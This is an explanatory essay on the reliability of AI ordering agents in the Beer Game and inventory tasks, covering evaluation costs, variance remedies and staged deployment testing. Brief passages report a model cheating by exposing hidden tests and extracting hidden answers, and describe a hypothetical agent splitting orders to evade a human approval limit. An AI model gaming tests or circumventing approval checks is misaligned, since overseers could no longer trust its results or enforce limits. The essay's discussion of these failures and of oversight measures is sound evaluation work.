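Evaluations of agents have so few runs largely because runs are expensive. The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, detecting a one-point difference between two agents would take about 15 billion tokens, with each agent making 36 passes over 500 tasks. To limit costs, Mustahsan and colleagues used only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions and ran one research agent 8 times per question instead of 64.

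Long business simulations cost more to repeat. In the original Vending-Bench, an agent could read up to 30,000 tokens of history before each of 2,000 messages, or up to 60 million tokens in one run. If simulating a year costs 100 dollars, five runs cost 500 dollars, and even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, which cost 29,900 dollars. Running them in parallel saves weeks but no money. Shorter runs cost less each, so the same budget covers more of them, but they miss failures that appear only after months of simulated time.

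A tester who needs the 1% bound can stop at the first failure, because the agent can no longer pass. If the agent fails in 5% of runs, the test ends after about 20 runs on average and costs about 2,000 dollars. Only a reliable agent is likely to need most of the 299 runs, and even one with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once and not passing. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 473 runs for the same bound.

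## What reduces variance and limits the worst losses

### Majority voting

The simplest remedy that Long and colleagues tried for their erratic Beer Game agents was majority voting. Each week, the software asked the model for the same order 10 or 100 times and placed the most common answer. Even with 100 samples, orders stayed widely scattered and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median order instead gave similar results. A 25-week game with 100 samples per order takes 10,000 calls to the model. Voting does work well on questions with two possible answers when the model is right more than half the time. If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 100 answers is right about 98% of the time.

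Long and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model has a poor ordering policy, so more samples only repeat the same poor reasoning. The second is that voting leaves some noise in each decision, and the supply chain amplifies it.

Neither a poor policy nor amplification is a sufficient explanation alone. A poor policy makes runs expensive, but it doesn't make them differ. A model that failed to count the beer on its way every time would over-order in the same way in all 30 runs. In the linear model, the variance of orders is proportional to the variance of the decision shocks. If voting cut the shock variance to a tenth at every stage, the variance of the factory's orders would also fall to a tenth, and their standard deviation to about a third. The amplification theorem therefore explains why the factory's orders vary more than the retailer's, but not why voting failed.

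One possible reason is that the model is often nearly undecided. Suppose it chooses between ordering 40 and 60 cases, and slightly prefers 40:

| Share of samples for 40 | Chance of ordering 60 with one sample | With a vote of 10 | With a vote of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 55% | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| 52% | 48% | 45% | 34% |

Voting across several answers removes the randomness when the model clearly prefers one answer, but leaves most of it when the answers are almost tied. Near-ties are plausible if the model switches between two methods, for example if it sometimes counts the beer already on its way and sometimes ignores it.

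The policy may also be unstable. Players in the linear model correct their mistakes, so disturbances fade, but an agent that overreacts when stock runs out can make them grow. Suppose the gap between two runs doubles every two weeks until it reaches some maximum. Cutting the initial gap to a tenth then delays the same spread by less than seven weeks, and by the end of a 25-week game the orders are as scattered as before. In that case, both of Long and colleagues' explanations are partly right, because the poor policy amplifies the remaining noise. Publishing how the votes split each week would help distinguish near-ties from instability.

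Removing all randomness would still not guarantee good orders. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, had language models write ordering rules as code, which always places the same order for the same stock. On six problems small enough to solve exactly, the rule written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum.

### Spending caps

A guardrail leaves the model unchanged and blocks some of its actions. Long and colleagues gave each Beer Game player a fixed budget and blocked orders that exceeded the remaining money. In 25-week games with Qwen-3 4B, this cut the mean cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and reduced the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%.

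The cap works because panic buying causes many of the worst losses, and a budget limits how much an oversized order can grow on its way up the chain.

The cap also reduced average costs in the 20-week games, by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama remained unreliable, with its CV falling only from 46% to 37%. The CV understates the improvement because the mean also fell; the standard deviation of Llama's costs dropped by about half, from roughly 960 to 460. Qwen's average cost fell by only 3% in the 20-week game. Late over-orders have more time to become expensive in a longer game, which may explain part of the difference from the shorter game, but the two results are hard to compare because it is unclear which Qwen model played the shorter one.

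The limit was twice the total customer demand, which a firm doesn't know in advance. Customers buy 184 cases in the 25-week game, so if a case costs one unit of money, each player can buy 368. A firm that set this limit and then faced demand for 500 cases could not buy enough. If customers wanted only 60 cases, the same limit would let each player buy about six times as much as it needed. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a limit can be too loose to give much protection or tight enough to do harm, but they tested only a limit based on the true demand.

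A limit on total spending also does little to stop one large order early in the game. In the earlier example of an over-order spreading up the chain, customers buy 100 cases in 25 weeks, so each player's budget would be 200 cases. The factory's order of 132 cases in week 6 brings its total to only 152, so the cap would not block it. In the standard game, a factory that used its whole budget of 368 cases in week 1 would pay more than 3,000 for storage, about twice the average cost of an entire game without a cap. A limit of 20 cases per order would prevent both mistakes but would slow the response to a real surge in demand.

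A spending cap doesn't help when an agent does too little. A cap would have blocked the payment of over $9,000 that Claude Opus 4.8 made for a "membership" in Vending-Bench 2, but it would have changed nothing in the Vending-Bench run where Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped trading.

### Training the model on the game

Post-training changes how the model itself decides. Long and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which improves a model by comparing several attempts at the same task.

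The software first plays a group of complete games, called rollouts, with the current model in all four roles. Customer demand is random, with an average that stays constant within a game but varies between games, for instance from 5 to 20 cases a week.

It then scores each order by the costs that the player incurs from that week until the end of the game. An order in week 3 therefore counts as expensive if it fills the warehouse in week 10. The software compares this cost with the same player's cost from the same week onward in the other games. If $C_i$ is the cost in game $i$, $\bar C$ the group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation, the order's advantage is

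$$A_i = \frac{\bar C - C_i}{s}.$$

For four games with costs of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, the mean is 1,100 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is about 187:

| Cost | Saving compared with the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 200 | +1.07 |
| 1,000 | 100 | +0.53 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,400 | −300 | −1.60 |

Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

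$$\text{average of } A \cdot \log \pi_\theta(\text{order} \mid \text{situation}) \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an order. The first term makes the orders from the 900 game more likely and those from the 1,400 game less likely. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the model close to the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The updated model plays a new group of games, and the process repeats. Many other training methods need a second model that predicts future costs, which is difficult when costs arrive weeks late and each player sees only part of the chain. GRPO avoids this by comparing actual results.

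After training, Qwen-3 4B's mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 13%. The cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353, below the untrained model's average. No order in the 30 test games reached 100 cases, even without a spending cap, though 100 cases is still more than 12 times what customers buy in a week.

The training rewards low costs, not low variance. An ordering policy that always costs 1,000 is as good on average as one that costs 800 or 1,200 with equal probability. Variance probably fell because extreme orders are expensive in this game, so a model that learns to reduce costs places fewer of them. Repeated updates also tend to concentrate probability on the orders that did best, which makes the model's choices less random. On a task where gambling gives better average results, the same training could make an agent less reliable,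 because it would favour agent B over the steadier but slightly more expensive agent A.

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how strongly training penalizes a disastrous game. If the most expensive game in the table had cost 14,000 instead of 1,400, its advantage would change only from −1.60 to −1.73. The other three games would have advantages between +0.56 and +0.60, so the model would learn almost nothing about which of them was better. In a group of four, no game's advantage can fall below −1.73, but larger groups allow lower values.

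Training on CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs, would target large losses directly. With a 75% CVaR, only the game that cost 1,400 in the group of four would count. This objective ranks agent A above agent B. But most games would not affect training, and at the 95% level only one game in 20 counts, so training would need many more games. A weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR would use every game and still penalise the worst ones more heavily. Long and colleagues cite research on CVaR training but did not test it.

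The evaluation of the trained model used a single demand path, the standard jump from 4 to 8 cases a week. The training games had no such jump, so the model handled a pattern that was not in its training. But 30 runs on one path can't show how it would handle seasonal demand, a collapse in sales or a supplier that delivers late.

### Comparing the worst runs

The capped model and the trained model have almost the same coefficient of variation, but their worst runs are at different distances from the mean. The figures for the cap are approximate and were calculated from the published percentages.

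| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Worst of 30 runs | Worst run, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no cap | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 | 3.1 |
| Untrained, with cap | 1,240 | 150 | 1,570 | 2.2 |
| Trained, no cap | 952 | 124 | 1,353 | 3.2 |

A worst run 2.2 standard deviations above the mean is typical for a set of 30. If costs followed a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 100 such sets would contain a run at least 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This fits how the two remedies work. The cap blocks the largest orders, which cuts off the tail, while training made costs lower and less variable but may have left occasional runs that are much worse than the rest.

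But one maximum per condition is weak evidence for this. If the trained model's worst run had cost 1,200 instead of 1,353, it would have been only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The trained model's worst run also cost less than the capped model's. Long and colleagues found that adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain, and they recommend using one or the other. For a firm that mainly fears rare disasters, a cap is still worth its small cost, because 30 good runs don't rule out a failure rate of several percent.

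### Training each stage on its own costs

Companies in a supply chain may not want to share their data, so Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four roles, using only that role's costs and experience. The models' orders remained widely scattered, with extreme orders in later weeks, and average costs were higher than without training. Adding the spending cap helped, but not enough to make up for the failed training.

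Long and colleagues conclude that separate companies pursuing their own goals don't learn to coordinate. This is plausible, because in the example where the retailer orders 20 cases instead of 4, the mistake costs the retailer 18 and the factory 760. A retailer that learns only from its own costs has little reason to avoid that mistake.

But the successful training also judged each player by its own costs. Long and colleagues tried both total and individual costs as the reward, found that individual costs worked better, and used that version for their main results. The clearest remaining difference is that all four roles trained one shared model. When the factory incurs high costs in a game, the update also changes how the model orders as a retailer, because both roles use the same parameters. The shared model also learns from all four roles' decisions instead of one role's. Separate models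 trained at the same time may also struggle because each has to adapt to partners whose behaviour keeps changing. Training four separate models on total costs would show whether the reward or the shared model matters more, but Long and colleagues report no such test.

If the shared model is what matters, a firm may be able to train one without seeing its partners' accounts. The training takes place in a simulation with invented demand, so the firm could simulate the whole supply chain if it knew roughly what its partners' costs and delivery times were. But the good results come from games in which the same trained model played all four roles. A trained retailer that buys from an untrained wholesaler might do much worse.

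### Sharing information

Long and colleagues also added a coordinating program that told all four players, not just the retailer, what customers had bought that week. In the 20-week game, average costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen and 38% for GPT-4o mini.

More information did not always help. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock levels and incoming beer helped little and often made orders swing more. People seem to make better use of such data. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing inventory information reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect among human players.

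The savings from different remedies overlap. For GPT-5 mini, the spending cap alone cut the average cost from 2,142 to 1,608, and adding shared demand lowered it only to 1,596. For Llama, adding shared demand to the cap still saved 14%.

Long and colleagues report average costs for these tests, not how much the runs differed. Sharing demand data could reduce the variance from the agents' own decisions as well as the variance from demand, since a wholesaler that sees customers still buying 4 cases has reason to doubt an order for 20. A tester could measure that effect only by repeating the constant-demand experiment with and without sharing.

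### Prompts that set a goal or a risk attitude

A cautious owner might tell an agent to avoid risk. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents to avoid risk, seek it or stay neutral in a 24-week Beer Game with random demand between 0 and 8 cases. The risk-averse agents over-ordered to avoid running out. The risk-seeking agents kept little stock and accepted shortages, and the neutral agents balanced the cost of holding stock against the cost of shortages. In a second version, players could also see their supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times. The table shows the variation in orders as a multiple of the variation in customer demand.

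| Attitude | Retailer | Retailer, with shared data | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 6.1 | 4.8 | 54,216 | 378 |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.8 | 109 | 6.3 |
| Risk-seeking | 1.5 | 2.4 | 246 | 112 |

The cautious instruction produced by far the most variable orders. A variance ratio of 54,216 implies that the manufacturer's orders had a standard deviation of roughly 600 cases, while customers bought about 4 cases a week. The agents were cautious only about running out of stock, which is reckless for a firm that has to pay for excess stock. An instruction to be careful should therefore name the losses it is meant to prevent.

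Sharing data helped the risk-averse and neutral agents at every stage. For the risk-seeking agents, it increased variance by 63% at the retailer and 51% at the wholesaler. These figures measure variation within a game, not between repeated games.

Even small changes to a prompt's wording can affect an agent's costs. When Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their own figures Llama 4 Maverick's average cost fell by 15%, GPT-5 mini's rose by 22% and Qwen's rose by 70%. GPT-5 mini's runs vary so much that chance could explain its increase, but chance probably doesn't explain Qwen's. A firm that rewords a prompt therefore needs to test the agent again.

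### Human approval of large orders

A person can check orders above a certain size before they go out. Suppose agent B's bad months each come from one huge order, and a manager catches 80% of them in time to bring the month's cost back to 800. Bad months then occur 1% of the time instead of 5%. The mean monthly cost falls from 960 to 832, and the chance of at least one bad month in a year falls from 46% to 11%.

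The manager has to recognise the mistake, which is harder in a supply chain. When the factory in the earlier example orders 132 cases, its manager sees an incoming order for 68 and a backlog of 52, so ordering 132 looks justified. The original mistake was the retailer's order for 20, which may be too small to need approval. Showing managers the actual customer demand would make both errors easier to spot.

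Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a broader form of human control with 69 participants in a classroom. Each participant managed the stock of up to three products, with demand based on real sales data. An ordering formula suggested a quantity, and a language model could change it. The score is the profit earned as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

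| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing the advice of both | 0.534 |

People improved the results when they made the final decision on every order, but their occasional guidance brought no gain over the model working alone. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.08 when people decided with advice from both, and 0.06 when the model decided alone. Human control therefore raised the average without making the results more consistent, although some of that spread reflects differences between participants.

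These results don't directly support having a manager approve only large orders. On one product, some deliveries never arrived, and the model didn't always notice. Participants corrected for this by ordering more than the model suggested. A manager who reviews only unusually large orders would never see an order that is too small. People also make extreme mistakes, like the student team whose costs in the Beer Game reached 208,920, so a spending cap should apply to the manager's orders as well.

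### Comparison with ordering formulas

The players in the linear model follow a standard order-up-to rule: they order enough beer to bring their stock plus beer on order up to a target. Without decision shocks, repeated runs of this rule with the same demand give identical results. Long and colleagues did not test such a rule against their agents, but its cost in the Beer Game is easy to calculate.

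If each player starts with the usual 12 cases in stock and 4 arriving each week, and has a fixed target of 24 cases, the rule means ordering exactly what the player has just been asked for. When customer demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week in week 5, the retailer's stock falls to 8, 4 and then 0, just as the first larger delivery is about to arrive. Each supplier's stock falls the same way, one week after that of the stage below it. No player ever has a backlog, and all of them have zero stock from week 10 onward.

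| Player | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Retailer | 30 |
| Wholesaler | 36 |
| Distributor | 42 |
| Factory | 48 |
| Whole chain | 156 |

On the same demand path, the trained Qwen-3 4B incurs six times the cost of this rule, and the untrained version ten times. The best AI configuration in the 20-week game had an average cost of 652, more than four times that of the rule.

The comparison favors the rule, because a target of 24 happens to cover exactly three weeks of demand at 8 cases. If customers had switched to 12 cases, the same rule would eventually leave the factory owing 12 cases, the distributor 24, the wholesaler 36 and the retailer 48. The chain would then pay 120 a week until someone raised the targets. A rule with a forecast would raise them automatically, but would also amplify changes in demand. Still, a test that leaves out such a simple rule can't show that an agent is worth its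 risk. Long and colleagues claim an 80% saving, but they compare agents only with students.

Wang and colleagues compared their model, which could look up supply-chain training material, with two simple rules in a set of Beer Game scenarios, and report that the model did better in most of them. Baek and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,320 single-product inventory problems. They compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with an order-up-to formula that also limits the size of each order, and combined the two in both directions.

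| Average score | Formula alone | Model alone | Formula advises, model orders | Model forecasts, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Steady demand, reliable deliveries | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Rising demand, reliable deliveries | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Unpredictable deliveries, a quarter of orders lost | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |

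The formula was best when its assumptions held, and the model sometimes mistook noise for trends. When orders went missing, the formula kept counting them as in transit and bought too little, while the model could often work out that they were lost. The better combination therefore depends on what is likely to go wrong. A firm with reliable suppliers and changing demand should use the model to forecast demand and the formula to set orders. If deliveries often fail, it should use the model to set the final order, perhaps with a cap.

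The model also responded less to costs than the formula did, which shows that an agent can be fairly steady and still barely adjust its purchases to the costs that should determine them. The model had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost as much as storing a case for one period, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much. With the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

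These scores don't show how large the worst losses were, because Baek and colleagues set every negative score to zero to keep a few huge losses from dominating the average. A method that lost a hundred times the possible profit on a problem would get the same score there as one that broke even. This is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but it removes the cases that matter most for reliability.

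A model can also write the ordering rule instead of placing the orders. In the study by Baek, each model received a description of a type of problem, had up to an hour of computing time to test ideas, and returned a program that ran without the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol needed about ten minutes to write a rule for one warehouse with fixed delivery times. The rule estimates how much stock will remain when a new order arrives, and orders enough to reach a target. This rule and a second one for variable delivery times together came within 0.5% of the best comparison method, or beat it, on all 26 problems. The comparison methods included order-up-to rules tuned separately for each problem.

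This approach moves the randomness to when the model writes the program. Another request might produce a different and worse rule, but the firm can test a rule before using it. The 299 test runs that would cost 29,900 dollars with an agent cost almost nothing with a written rule, and take seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

Baek's problems are simpler than running a shop. The costs and the distribution of demand are known, and the rules for fixed delivery times never have to handle a lost order. A written rule handles only the situations it was coded for, so a firm that uses one still needs a person or an agent to notice when a supplier has stopped delivering.

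## Testing an agent for deployment

Suppose a retailer with 20 shops wants an agent to reorder its stock. The agent would place about 1,000 orders a month, worth $400,000 in total, with suppliers the retailer has already approved. A buyer using an ordering formula does this work now.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on programs that learn by trial and error, recommends testing such systems in stages. Developers begin with stored scenarios and stress tests in a simulator, then replay real data. The system next runs alongside the existing one without acting, then takes over a small part of the work. Developers put it into full operation only after they have tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old system. The same order suits the retailer, because it can reject a bad agent in simulation for a few thousand dollars.

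### The loss the retailer cannot accept

Before any test, the retailer should write down how large a loss it could not absorb. Suppose it has 100,000 dollars in reserve. If the agent cost it more than that in a month, through unsellable stock, empty shelves or payments to the wrong account, it could not pay its staff. The owners accept one such month in 20 years, which is one month in 240, or 0.42%.

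These two numbers determine the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 240, the retailer needs 718 simulated months without such a loss. If a simulated year costs 100 dollars, as in the earlier example, the test would cost about 6,000 dollars.

The definition of failure also has to cover how the agent reaches its result, so that paying an unapproved supplier counts as a failure even if the goods arrive. Pan and colleagues write that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence for both. The operating conditions might be 3,000 products, 50 suppliers and orders in English. Good results under those conditions would be little evidence of how the agent would handle fresh fish or a supplier who writes in Polish.

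### Past demand and stressed demand

Simulating demand from past sales, the obvious source, has two weaknesses. First, sales records understate demand when a product sold out. If a shop sold 40 cases because it had only 40, an agent that stocks 60 gets no credit for the extra customers it could have served. Second, the model's training data may cover the period being simulated, so an agent that starts a run in February 2020 could stock up on toilet paper in anticipation of the shortage. Changing the dates and product names reduces this problem, though a capable model may still recognise the pattern.

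The 718 months should contain ordinary and bad conditions in roughly the proportions the retailer expects. A separate set of stress tests then uses much worse conditions, such as demand tripling or collapsing, the main supplier stopping deliveries, or a price list arriving with a misplaced decimal point. These runs can't be added to the failure rate without the weighting described earlier. Pan and colleagues want stress tests to establish how performance declines and whether the operator can detect, contain and recover from a failure. An agent that loses money when demand collapses may still pass if it cuts its orders and alerts the buyer.

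The retailer should test its existing formula on the same demand as the agent in both sets of runs. If the formula also loses 100,000 dollars when the main supplier fails, the retailer needs a second supplier more than a better agent.

### Faults, renamed fields and reworded instructions

In real use, software fails and people phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues tested both on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They divided an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1:

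$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under disturbance}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right).$$

An agent that drops from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

For the fault test, their software introduced a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. About 30% of the faults were timeouts, 25% were server errors and 20% were rate-limit errors. The rest included lost connections and incomplete or garbled replies. For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A third test renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

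Most models handled the faults and the new formats well, scoring close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Rewording caused more problems, and its effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has a limited effect. On GAIA the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

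The contrast between faults and rewording is probably weaker than it looks, because the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the software itself repeated a disturbed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it passed the fault on to the agent. The share of calls that failed from the agent's point of view was therefore only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%.$$

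An agent that makes 20 calls per task would encounter no failures in about 65% of its tasks. The rewording test may have been harsher than intended. The only automatic checks that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed leftover formatting and very short texts, so some reworded versions may have lost a detail that the agent needed.

The retailer can keep its own instructions fixed, but it doesn't control what suppliers and shop managers write, so it should test the agent on reworded versions of their messages. It should also test changes that alter the meaning, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out. If a supplier starts packing 24 bottles to a case instead of 12, an agent that overlooks the change will order twice as many bottles as the retailer needs, and no software will report an error.

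Some runs should also combine disturbances. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) says that what matters for a travel agent is how many of 1,000 bookings succeed when customers phrase the request differently and the booking system sometimes fails. A late delivery, a vague email and a timeout may each be harmless alone, but all three on one morning could lead the agent to order the same goods twice. For orders, the retailer should compare costs rather than accuracy with and without the disturbances.

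### Recognising likely failures

The buyer could carefully check 100 orders a month, but not 1,000. Checking 100 helps only if the agent can pick out the orders that are likely to be wrong.

Calibration and discrimination both matter in judging an agent's stated confidence. Calibration means that confidence matches the results, so that 80% of orders given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right orders get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right order has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

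Suppose two agents each get 50 of 1,000 orders wrong. Agent D assigns 95% confidence to every order. Agent E assigns 90% confidence to 100 orders, 40 of which are wrong, and 99% to the other 900, 10 of which are wrong.

| Measure | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Brier score (1 is perfect) | 0.953 | 0.957 |
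| Wrong orders left after 100 checks | 45 | 10 |

D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show the buyer which orders to check, and 100 random checks find only five mistakes. E is overconfident about its doubtful orders, but the buyer finds 40 mistakes by checking them. The two agents have nearly the same Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. Rabanser and colleagues use this score as the only measure of predictability in their overall reliability score, so a buyer should check discrimination separately.

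Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved from a low level on τ-bench, but stagnated on GAIA and got worse for some of the newest models. On τ-bench, dropping an agent's least confident answers raised accuracy on the remaining tasks no more than dropping answers at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better. All the models were also overconfident on τ-bench. This is bad news for the retailer, because ordering from approved suppliers is closer to τ-bench than to GAIA.

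An agent should also state its confidence before it acts, because by the end of a customer-service task it may have already paid the refund. A purchasing agent, for example, should state its confidence before it sends an order. If its confidence turns out to be uninformative, the retailer can choose orders for review another way, such as picking those that differ most from the quantities the ordering formula gives.

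*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review agents need when their confidence doesn't reliably identify their mistakes. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence, and a rule decided which answers went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

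Reviewing 39.2% of cases seems like a lot for a gain of about three points. If a clinician who never erred had checked that share of cases at random, GPT-5.4's accuracy would have risen to about 83%. The calculation behind the 39.2% figure probably allows for reviewers' mistakes and a statistical margin.

Chatrath and colleagues could test many review rules on the same saved answers because checking one patient's record doesn't affect the next. With stock orders, however, if the buyer halves an order in week 3, stock levels will be different in week 5 and the agent will order something else. The retailer therefore needs new simulated runs for each review rule it wants to compare.

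### Counting broken rules separately

An agent can keep costs low by breaking rules. Suppose the buyer must approve every order above 5,000 dollars, and the agent splits an order for 12,000 into three orders of 4,000. The shelves are full and the cost score improves.

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made changes without permission, got payments wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of company policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers attribute these errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. A stock agent could make the same kind of mistake with a quantity, a discount or a tax rate.

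GPT-4o rated the severity of these violations, and the conversion of its ratings into weights was lenient. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale as "high" severity, with exposed personal data and security problems as examples. The final score counts nearly all of that range as medium, at half the full weight. A retailer can avoid most of these problems by having an ordinary program check every order and payment against its list of suppliers, prices and limits. The retailer would still need a person or a model to read the agent's emails for false promises.

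METR (2026) found that a test result can depend mostly on how cheating is treated. In June 2026, it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Some of the model's submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

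| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

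The retailer should count a run with a serious violation as failed, whatever its profit, and report how often this happens. It should not treat every case that an agent hands to a person as unfinished work, because this would favour agents that guess. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case over.

### Limits fixed before the test

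The retailer should set its limits before it sees any results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. It might choose these:

| Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|
| Monthly loss above 100,000 dollars | None in 718 simulated months |
| Average monthly cost | Below that of the formula on the same demand |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of months | No more than 20% above the formula's |
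| Average cost with faults and reworded messages | No more than 5% above the undisturbed cost |
| Wrong orders above 2,000 dollars | At least 80% sent to the buyer for review |
| Payments to unapproved accounts, split orders | None |

Developers usually adjust an agent's instructions until it passes, which weakens the test. An agent with a 1-in-240 chance of causing an intolerable loss each month has a 5% chance of getting through all 718 months without one. If the developers try 20 versions this bad, each on a separate set of 718 months, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by choosing the review rule on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it once on cases they didn't use to choose it. If no rule meets the target, the agent doesn't qualify. For the retailer, this means withholding some demand paths and supplier messages from the developers.

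### Running in parallel without effect

An agent that passes can next work with live data in shadow mode. It reads the real stock levels and emails and proposes orders, but the retailer sends only the buyer's orders. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in medicine because it exposes errors without risk to patients. For the retailer, it will reveal practical problems, such as a supplier who sends price lists as photographs.

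A serious weakness of shadow mode for stock control is that each morning the agent sees the stock that resulted from the buyer's orders, not its own. If it proposed 400 cases on Monday instead of 40, the surplus never appears, and the agent starts Tuesday with a healthy stock level. Errors therefore can't build up over the weeks as they do in the Beer Game, and an agent that overreacts gets no replies to the emails it would have sent. A month of sensible proposals in shadow mode is closer to 30 separate one-day tests than to a month of continuous work.

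The retailer can partly correct for this by keeping a simulated stock record and showing the agent only that record. It adds the agent's proposed orders after the usual delivery delay and subtracts real customers' purchases. The retailer still has to guess what customers would have bought when the real shelf was empty, and how suppliers would have responded to the agent's orders.

### Small stakes

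The next stage gives the agent real orders in two of the 20 shops. It pays from a separate account with a limited balance, and the buyer can take over within an hour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt, watching for 24 to 48 hours and reverting if results get worse. Two shops are within that range, at 10% of the business, but two days is far too short to judge stock orders. If deliveries take two weeks, the agent's first mistakes only begin to cost money in the third week. Three months would cover about six cycles of ordering and delivery.

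The retailer should decide before the trial starts which failures will end it, such as a single payment to an unapproved account or $10,000 of surplus stock. Otherwise the people who championed the agent will decide case by case whether a bad week is reason to stop.

Three months in two shops produce about 300 orders. If all are right, the error rate per order is probably below 1%. But six shop-months without a disaster are still compatible with a monthly disaster rate of up to 39% per shop. A small live trial can uncover conditions that the simulation missed, but it can't replace the 718 months.

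### Monitoring and repeated tests

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to set up full logging before an agent starts work, with every reasoning step and tool call searchable by task, date and outcome. Pan and colleagues recommend also logging the software version, the permissions checked and any human intervention. They want each order or payment to pass through a separate program that the agent can't switch off. Depending on the danger, this program can respond with anything from an extra log entry to a complete stop.

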